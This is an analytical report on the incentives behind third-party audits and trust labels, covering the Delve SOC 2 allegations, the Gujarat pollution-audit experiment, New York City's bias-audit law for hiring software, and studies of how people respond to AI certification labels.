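Many software companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which a US accounting firm gives its opinion on how the company protects data. A Type II report covers whether the company's safeguards worked over a period of months. AI companies commonly use these reports to reassure buyers, although the reports don't cover how an AI model behaves. Preparing for the audit is tedious, and dozens of vendors now sell software to help. Some of these vendors also refer their clients to auditors.

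Accountants were already uneasy about this business at the start of 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes unnamed vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours, and small firms that sign large numbers of reports for clients the vendors send them. A director at Schellman, which certified Anthropic, complained of reports that were "all exactly the same" apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheaper firms, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing them.

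In March 2026 an anonymous writer made much more serious allegations against one vendor, a start-up called Delve. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for a former client and relies largely on reports, many of them drafts, that became public through an unprotected spreadsheet.

One allegation is that the reports were nearly identical. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, and almost as many shared a grammatical mistake.

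DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. Some drafts still lacked the client's signature and description of its business, but already contained the tests, their results and the auditor's final opinion. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers.

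The third allegation concerns trust pages, the public web pages on which companies list their security measures. The writer's employer could publish a complete one as soon as it logged in to Delve, before doing any of the work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and exercises in recovering lost data, but according to the writer, the employer never did either.

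Delve denies producing fake reports or evidence. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve provides software and draft reports, while independent, licensed auditors test the client's controls and issue the final report. Clients can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. The company attributes the similar wording to common standards and to templates that the auditors supply. It describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points for clients to edit.

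This explanation works well for the shared sentences, since companies that use similar cloud services and the same template would have similar descriptions, but less well for the shared results. If each of 259 companies had a 90% chance of losing no customers over the period, the chance that none of them lost any would be about 1 in 700 billion (0.9^259). The results in these reports can't all have come from examining the clients.

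But they could have been placeholders for auditors to replace after testing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the template unchanged, while Delve maintains that they tested independently. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show who is right. Even if the text was a placeholder, a busy auditor could easily leave a clean result in place when the draft already contains one.

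By the writer's own account, their employer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when software gave false answers to a customer's questions. As an insider, the writer can give more detail than an outsider could, but also has a reason to shift the blame.

Delve's position changed somewhat within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the company apologised to customers for the inconvenience and acknowledged that it had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. It offered free re-audits, removed some auditors from its network and halted any automation that touched auditors' work. It still rejected the allegations, and said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought its product under false pretences, stolen data and started a smear campaign. If true, that bears on the writer's motives but doesn't explain the identical results.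 Neither statement addresses the trust pages.

*The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, which promotes a competing product, dates the first denial to 20 March. Around 3 April, the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme, shortly after a separate allegation that Delve had copied another company's software. Y Combinator's decision does not establish anything about the audits.

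The dispute has also reached a US federal court in Texas. ComplianceHub (2026) describes a class action that followed a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies experts to AI developers. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, widely used open-source software whose maker had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. The amended complaint of 5 April names Delve as a defendant and accuses it of fabricating at least 494 compliance reports. As of April 2026, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable.

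The plaintiffs may have trouble connecting the audits to the breach. Mercor was not Delve's client, and the attackers used stolen credentials to publish poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. A rigorous audit might or might not have led LiteLLM's maker to protect those credentials better.

Whatever the courts decide, the arrangement gives almost everybody involved a reason to want a quick, clean report. The client needs it to close a sale, the vendor wants to keep the client, and the auditor wants more referrals. Even the buyer may not check the report closely. According to DeepDelver, many large companies never opened it and just ticked a box to record that they had received it.

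### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives change results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own regulator-approved auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms".

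The two-year experiment began in 2009 and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers also did back-checks, visiting a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

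Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (airborne soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if the auditors had written down whatever would pass.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem.

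The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. It could order a plant to close, so these plants had reason to fear an honest report.

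The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment may have mattered most, auditors may have responded mainly to the back-checks, or the higher fee may have let them afford to do the job. Copying only one part may therefore not produce the same result. Gujarat's regulator itself adopted random assignment in 2015.

### Would current remedies change the incentives?

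*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argues that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Auditors therefore need strong incentives to report accurately. The new rules in Gujarat gave auditors those incentives and the regulator imposed the consequences, but most current proposals for AI do less.

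Accreditation is the most established remedy. An accreditation body examines a certifier's procedures, reads some of its files and watches some of its audits. This should catch incompetent certifiers and obvious conflicts of interest. In the EU each country has a single national accreditation body, so certifiers can't easily shop for a lenient one. But Gujarat's auditors had official approval while they were making up readings, and so did TÜV Rheinland while it was certifying PIP. An auditor can behave well while someone is watching, and accreditors don't normally repeat the tests to check the results.

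Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns American auditors that they may lose their independence if they depend on one software vendor for referrals, or let the vendor set their deadlines or fees. Contracts that stop an auditor from criticising the vendor, or make the auditor pay it for access to evidence, can also prevent a proper examination. An auditor who can't remove such a threat should turn down the work.

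Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains how the AICPA, the accounting profession's institute, wants to find auditors who ignore these standards. Accounting firms already review each other's work. If a reviewer sees warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, the institute now suggests comparing several SOC 2 reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work broke professional standards.

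This would be a good way to catch the kind of copying alleged in the Delve case, though neither article mentions the company. It would not catch an auditor who writes five different reports and invents the results in each, because the reviewer reads the auditor's papers, whereas the engineers in Gujarat went back to the chimney. Clients would still choose their auditors, often from a vendor's list.

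Buyers can do a little checking themselves. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends asking for written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out the tests. It also advises companies to pick at random five to ten of the safeguards they advertise and see whether evidence for them exists. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask to run the same check on a supplier's safeguards.

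The British government has tried to build up the AI assurance industry, which sells services that measure and evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the industry. They added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap suggests this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Its main steps were an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026.

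In AI, unlike in Gujarat, even an honest evaluator may not know how to measure the danger. Better methods and skills would help with many of AI's testing problems, but they wouldn't change who chooses and pays the evaluator. If hundreds of firms compete for the same clients and buyers can't judge their work, growth in the industry could make the incentive problem worse, as competition seems to have done among New York's garages.

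In the United States, the 2026 debate has been about who may evaluate the most powerful models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), from The Next Web, reports that a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. Neither proposal is law.

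Government evaluators don't depend on a developer for their fees, which removes the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But they may still hope for a job at the developer later, or rely on its staff to tell them where to look. Licensing private evaluators would exclude some unqualified firms and let the government revoke a dishonest firm's licence. On the evidence from Gujarat, though, a licence matters less than who assigns the evaluator, who pays, and whether anyone repeats a sample of the tests.

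A scheme for hospital software that copied Gujarat's more closely might have vendors pay into a common fund and a health regulator assign each program at random to one of several qualified evaluators. For a fifth of the programs, a second team of nurses would compare a fresh sample of summaries with the patients' records. An evaluator whose results repeatedly looked better than the second team's would get no more work.

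Such a scheme would be harder to run than the one in Gujarat. Soot has a legal limit and an accepted way to measure it, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a summary left out something important. The largest AI models may have only a handful of qualified evaluators, so random assignment would make little difference. Developers would also have to open their systems to evaluators they hadn't picked, which they may resist, citing security or trade secrets.

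Another possibility, suggested by Avin and colleagues, is to pay bounties to outsiders who discover bias or safety problems, modelled on those that software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Bounty hunters earn nothing by declaring a system safe. But they look for the faults that pay best or are easiest to find, so a lack of claims is poor evidence of safety. The developer also normally decides which faults qualify.

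Random assignment also has a weakness in voluntary schemes, which include most AI certification. A vendor that dislikes its assigned evaluator can leave and buy a different seal. Gujarat's plants couldn't leave, because the law required the audit. But as Gujarat's old system showed, making an audit compulsory isn't enough if companies can choose their auditors. New York City's law on hiring software still lets employers do so.

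## New York City's bias audit law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, specifically the software that employers use for hiring and promotion. The City Council had passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, postponed the start twice while it wrote the rules. Employers covered by the law could not decline the audit as they could a voluntary certificate, but they could decide for themselves whether the law covered them.

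### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to give applicants a score, ranking or other simple output, but only if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rules, an employer does this only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including a person's decision (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

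Suppose a New York hospital uses a program to score applicants for nursing jobs. If the score counts for 40% of the decision, and the interview and references for 30% each, the law applies. If the hospital keeps the same program and applicants but raises the interview to 40% and cuts references to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other factor, and the hospital can reasonably conclude that the program is exempt.

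*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the public comments on the draft rules and found that civil society groups had often asked the city to close this loophole by removing the words "substantially assist", which employers could use to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them.

The law places its duties on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, even though a software vendor has usually built it and holds most of the data. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the result and publish a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. It doesn't have to offer them the option of a human decision unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

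Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law does not make clear whether the city should count violations by tool, job advertisement or applicant, so the total penalty for ignoring it is uncertain. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the highest rate.

### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups:

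impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 800 women apply to the hospital, and the program advances 60 men and 400 women. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the impact ratio for men is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Women have the highest selection rate, so their ratio is 1. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for each racial and ethnic category and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool only scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

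US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.6 does not prove illegal discrimination, because the men who applied might have had less nursing experience, but the hospital might have to justify it. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so the hospital must publish the 0.6 ratio but can keep using the program unless another law prevents it.

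### What the ratio leaves out

The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They don't cover age, disability, pregnancy or religion, although employers have long discriminated on these grounds. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case about biased hiring software. The software had automatically rejected older applicants, and a New York bias audit would not have required a comparison by age.

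The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good workers. If the hospital chose nurses by lottery, its impact ratios would be close to 1 in any large group of applicants. A program whose scores have nothing to do with nursing could therefore have excellent ratios in an audit, which is again a problem of construct validity.

For tools that score applicants, an impact ratio based on the median score can miss disparities in who employers select. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the hospital interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists reliance on measures that don't match how employers use the tools as one of the main weaknesses of the city's audits.

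Missing data is another problem, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose the program advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9 for women. It also advances 30 of another 100 people who didn't state their sex. If all of those people were women, the program would have advanced 75 of 200 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. Nobody can tell from the published ratio which of the two is closer to the truth. Gerchick and colleagues found that once they allowed for missing data, the tools in the public audits could often breach the four-fifths rule.

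An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable because in a group of five people, a single decision changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points. But in the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios on these grounds. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups, so an applicant from one of these groups may learn nothing from the audit.

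Employers and auditors have some choice over the data. They may combine an employer's records with those of other companies that use the same tool, so a better average can hide a poor result at one employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let them exclude data from certain periods if they disclose it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate these audits, and acknowledge problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of different groups and the reliability of the data.

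### The search for audits at 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

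About 95% of these employers had no public audit, but the study doesn't show how many of them broke the law. An employer may have no public audit because it doesn't use hiring software, or uses it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may have posted an audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can't count violations because an outsider can't tell them from lawful decisions that the rule doesn't apply.

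The researchers also sent the employers a survey, and 23 of the 26 that completed it said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Employers with bad results were probably less likely to publish them. The alternative is that nearly all hiring tools in New York treat the groups about equally, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply when the researchers asked about this, and it may have removed the audit because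 it had stopped using the tool.

Selective publication can make the public audits look reassuring even if half the tools have a problem. Suppose 100 employers each use one tool that the law covers, and 50 of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the employers with good results publish them, but only one of those with bad results does, about 95% of the public audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

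If an audit finds a ratio of 0.6, an employer's lawyer could reasonably recommend not publishing it. The published figure would give the EEOC or a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's penalties. Because Local Law 144 requires disclosure but doesn't protect employers from such lawsuits, those with the worst tools have the most to lose by obeying it.

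### What auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the aims of the law but thought it worked badly. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and some sell services that stricter rules would make more valuable, but they could describe things that no published audit would reveal.

Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The employer had the legal duty, but the vendor had the records, and confidentiality agreements sometimes prevented the auditor from seeing them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and assumed their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

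Some people guessed at missing demographic data. The rules forbid auditors to infer a person's sex or race, but interviewees reported that others still did so from applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. An impact ratio calculated from such figures could look exact without accurately describing the actual applicants.

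An auditor could also manipulate the result by selecting favorable data rather than inventing it. One interviewee said the rules give so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This interviewee had not done so, and the study doesn't show how often anyone does.

Employers and auditors disagreed about what "independent" meant. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and considered that independent enough. Some outside auditors also sold their clients advice on reducing bias, while others thought an auditor should never do this. A few firms refused to call themselves auditors and sold help with preparing for an audit, which two interviewees found more profitable. The city had no list of approved auditors and no professional standard to settle these disagreements.

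Auditors also described some benefits in the interviews. One said the audit was the first time their clients had gathered information about an AI system in a single document. Another thought it gave ordinary staff permission to question how their company used AI. An auditor compared some clients' reactions to the stages of grief, as they went from insisting that the data must be wrong to accepting that their tool had a problem. Not all of these clients would have checked their tools without the audit.

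### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and repeated its review of 32 companies' published audits.

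The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where the companies had posted the results. These are not legal findings, and a single company may account for several. But both teams reviewed public documents from the same companies, so a lack of evidence can't explain the whole difference.

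The department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Its review therefore could not catch employers that had published no audit.

Complaints were not going to expose those employers either. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, only three reached the right place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because rejected applicants rarely know that a program contributed to their rejection, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score.

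The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because null compliance would make widespread violations hard to see. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year and consult the city's technology office when reviewing the audits.

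The department refused, however, to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

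### Enforcement in 2026

In *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DLA Piper told its clients in January that the Comptroller had called enforcement "ineffective" and that the criticism might push the city to do more. By then the city had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, whose commissioner for the department, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement there. The department's refusals came from the previous administration, and Levine was free to reconsider them.

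By November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, which he set out shortly before a City Council hearing in October, emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

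The department is now better able to enforce Local Law 144 than it was during the Comptroller's review. It is less clear whether it has used this ability much on hiring audits, because its best-known initiatives of 2026 concern personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A penalty for an employer that hid a bad audit would be better evidence of change than a larger budget.

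### Public evidence or cover for employers?

One auditor defended Local Law 144 to Groves and colleagues as "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The auditor has a point, because the law made some employers publish their figures. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 public reports containing 116 bias audits and turned them into a public dataset. The published figures let researchers find the missing data and the misleading medians, whereas most voluntary certificates don't give outsiders enough information to find such faults.

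The law may also have changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. That would be a success if the tools were more biased than the people who replaced them, but nobody has to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters. A job seeker who sees a ratio of 0.7 and asks for a human decision could end up worse off if the recruiter is more biased than the tool.

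The case against the law is that it made hiring tools look safer than anyone had shown them to be. The law did not require companies to prove that their tools were unbiased, but according to Gerchick and colleagues, news outlets reported when it took effect that companies now had to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can truthfully advertise that an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias, and many readers will assume that it passed.

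The evidence that the law failed to protect applicants is stronger than the evidence that it misled them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that took part in the auditor interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a system of auditing that made hiring fairer. No study has measured whether discrimination rose or fell, but the law gives little protection to an applicant who can't find the audit, can't understand it and has no right to a human decision. Audits that are this hard to find and understand probably haven't reassured many applicants either. Trained students often failed to find one in half an hour. Publishing nothing may have shielded employers from criticism better than publishing an audit, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

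Some of these problems would be fairly simple to fix. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and having employers publish their audits in one place and one format. The city could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short statement explaining why. The department could then check these statements, and failing to file one would be a violation.

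A minimum impact ratio would be harder to get right. It would stop employers from publishing a very low ratio and continuing to use the tool. But if the minimum were 0.8, an employer with a ratio of 0.78 would have a strong reason to find an auditor who could raise it to 0.81, which might not take long with so much freedom over the data. If the city sets a minimum, it should also choose the auditors or repeat a sample of their calculations.

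## How people respond to trustworthiness labels

A label is quicker to read than an audit report like New York's, which can be hard to find and understand. But a strict certifier's label can look just like a lax certifier's, so readers can easily trust it too much or too little.

### What a label should be worth

In a hypothetical market, 70% of AI systems are sound, meaning that they meet the standard behind a voluntary label, and 30% are unsound. The makers of 30% of the sound systems and 60% of the unsound ones apply for the label. The second rate is higher because dubious sellers may have more to gain from a label, as Edelman's study of TRUSTe suggested. The certifier passes 95% of the sound applicants and, by mistake, 40% of the unsound ones.

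Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a labelled system is sound:

P(sound | label) = (S × a × p) ÷ (S × a × p + U × b × f)

S is the share of systems that are sound, a is the share of those whose makers apply, and p is the share of those applicants that pass. U, b and f are the same figures for unsound systems, so f is the rate of false passes. With the numbers above:

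- Sound and labelled: 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.1995
- Unsound and labelled: 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.072
- Chance that a labelled system is sound: 0.1995 ÷ (0.1995 + 0.072) = 73.5%

A buyer who ignored the label would put the chance that a system is sound at 70%, so the label should barely change anyone's mind. If the certifier passes 60% of the unsound applicants instead, the share of systems that are unsound and labelled rises to 0.108, and the chance that a labelled system is sound falls to 0.1995 ÷ 0.3075 = 64.9%. An unlabelled system would then be slightly more likely to be sound than a labelled one.

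Even this lax certifier filters out some unsound systems. Of the systems submitted to it, 54% are sound, compared with 65% of those it passes. But the applicants are worse than the market as a whole, and the test is too weak to make up the difference. In this market, a label is evidence that a system is sound only if the false-pass rate is below 47.5%. At that rate, sound and unsound systems are equally likely to end up with a label (0.30 × 0.95 = 0.60 × 0.475).

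The table gives the chance that a system is sound at several false-pass rates, first when labels are voluntary and then when every maker has to apply.

| False-pass rate | Voluntary: labelled | Voluntary: unlabelled | Compulsory: labelled | Compulsory: unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.7% | 63.2% | 97.8% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 84.7% | 65.5% | 91.7% | 12.7% |
| 40% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 84.7% | 16.3% |
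| 60% | 64.9% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 22.6% |

When everyone has to apply for a label, even one from a lax certifier is evidence that a system is sound, and a missing label is strong evidence that it isn't. When applying is voluntary, a missing label means very little unless the certifier is strict. A buyer therefore needs to know who applies as well as how often unsound systems pass. A typical label includes neither, and a certifier may not know its own false-pass rate, since it would have to find out which of the systems it passed were unsound.

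### Experiments with imaginary products

Many experiments on AI labels ask people to judge a system that doesn't exist. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302. The study used a real label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants considered AI in three high-stakes situations (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans) and three low-stakes ones (music, route planning and price comparison). The label increased trust in the AI and willingness to use it in both kinds of situation, but more when the stakes were high.

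The interviews suggested that a label could reduce worries about privacy more easily than worries about how well the AI performs. This makes sense for this label, since one of its reliability criteria, for example, is about keeping the service running, which has little to do with whether a diagnosis is correct. Yet in the survey, the label had its larger effect on the situations that included medical diagnosis.

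de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments on fictional systems. In the first, 128 people, recruited mostly through social media, imagined applying to a company that used a program called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Some of them saw a label for trustworthy AI. On seven-point scales, they rated the program's competence 0.95 points higher than the others did, and their intention to use such programs was 1.10 points higher.

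The second experiment, with 232 people, included a label that listed the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. People who saw the list rated MyJob's competence 0.55 points higher than people who saw the plain label. The list contained no further evidence about MyJob, and a seller with a poor product could print the same seven requirements on its own seal.

The third experiment had 846 participants, recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Ratings of competence averaged 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Intention to use the system rose from 3.40 to 4.04. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the average person who saw the label was still undecided. The label worked about as well for a music recommender as for a hiring program. Scharowski and colleagues found otherwise, but each person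 in their survey judged several situations, which may have made the stakes more noticeable.

Participants in the third experiment then rated another system, which came with a statement that it had no label. Those who had seen a label on the earlier system rated the new one's competence lower (3.92 compared with 4.21) and were less willing to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). Whether this reaction is a mistake depends on the market. If labels are mandatory, the reaction is probably too weak. If labels are voluntary and the certifier is lax, a small company that can't afford certification could lose customers for no good reason. The effect may also be smaller outside the laboratory, because real products rarely carry a notice that they are uncertified.

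These experiments confirm that a label can increase trust, which trust-washing depends on, but they can't test whether labels help people trust the right systems. MyJob has never screened an application, so there is no correct answer to whether it deserved a trust rating of 4.27 or 5.06. The researchers also told participants in the third experiment that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system, and it was reasonable to believe them. A fraudulent seal with the same description would presumably have had the same effect.

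### Does it matter who issued the label?

Other experiments found no general effect of seals on trust. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered online study, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified*, a consulting firm's summary of an experiment with 436 participants, also reports that seals had no effect on trust, although explanations of the AI improved people's understanding of it.

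A "trust tipping point" might explain the mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes this idea from earlier research, that a label may increase trust in a system that seems doubtful but add nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. The results of de Almeida and colleagues don't fit this idea very well. Without a label, people thought the low-stakes music recommender was more competent than the hiring program, but the label helped both about equally.

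The issuer is a more promising explanation, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought an AI system was. The issuer's credibility was also a key issue in interviews described in the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*.

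Preferring a credible issuer protects people only if they know who issued the label. Amtivo's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem* reports a survey of 1,560 UK adults in which 31.9% thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that the company had invented. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits from public alarm about fake marks, and the survey was not about AI. Still, people may give a mark that merely seems familiar some of the trust they mean to reserve for a respected institution.

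People also care about what the certifier examined. For high-risk uses, Kahdan and colleagues found that certifying the AI application itself inspired more confidence than certifying the development process or the company's management system. That preference is sound, because an audit of procedures can establish little about a program's errors. But for low-risk uses, certifying the management system seemed to work best. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants most wanted seals based on verification of the system but understood those seals least.

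### Trust before and after using a system

To find out whether a certificate makes people trust a bad system, researchers have to let people use such a system. In an online experiment, 644 participants used an AI system of varying reliability that identified bacterial infestations. Only some were told that it had a certificate. The researchers measured participants' trust and vigilance (roughly, how carefully they watched for mistakes) before and after they used the system. *Certified But Imperfect*, a research summary by the firm OwnYourAI, gives the average scores but not the length of the scales or the spread of the answers, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

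Before use, trust averaged 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Vigilance was lower for certified systems, at 3.67 compared with 3.87. The drop in vigilance may matter more than the rise in trust. If a hospital relies on doctors to catch errors in a program's summaries, a certificate that makes them check less carefully weakens that safeguard before anyone has seen how well the program works.

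After participants had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. This is reassuring because it suggests that people change their minds when they see a system's mistakes. When the system was unreliable, the certificate still reduced trust indirectly, because it had raised participants' expectations and so made them more disappointed by the poor performance. A seller who expects repeat business therefore has some reason not to advertise a certificate for a bad product.

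However, that correction depends on people noticing the errors. Participants must have had some way to judge the system's reliability for it to affect their trust. A doctor who reads a summary with no mention of penicillin has no such evidence, so the lower vigilance that a certificate brings could last for years. Buyers have the least need for certificates on products with obvious faults, such as a voice assistant that mishears its owner, and certificates are probably least dangerous there too.

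The experiment also found a surprising benefit of certification: it made participants more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct. OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance and calls the measure "relative AI reliance". Researchers normally calculate it from cases in which a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in seven out of ten such cases scores 70%.

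A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since a person who followed every piece of advice, good or bad, would score 100%. We also need to know what happens when the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. If certified systems also led more people to abandon correct answers, the certificate just made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. OwnYourAI reports no figure for those cases, so the result is weak evidence that certificates improve decisions.

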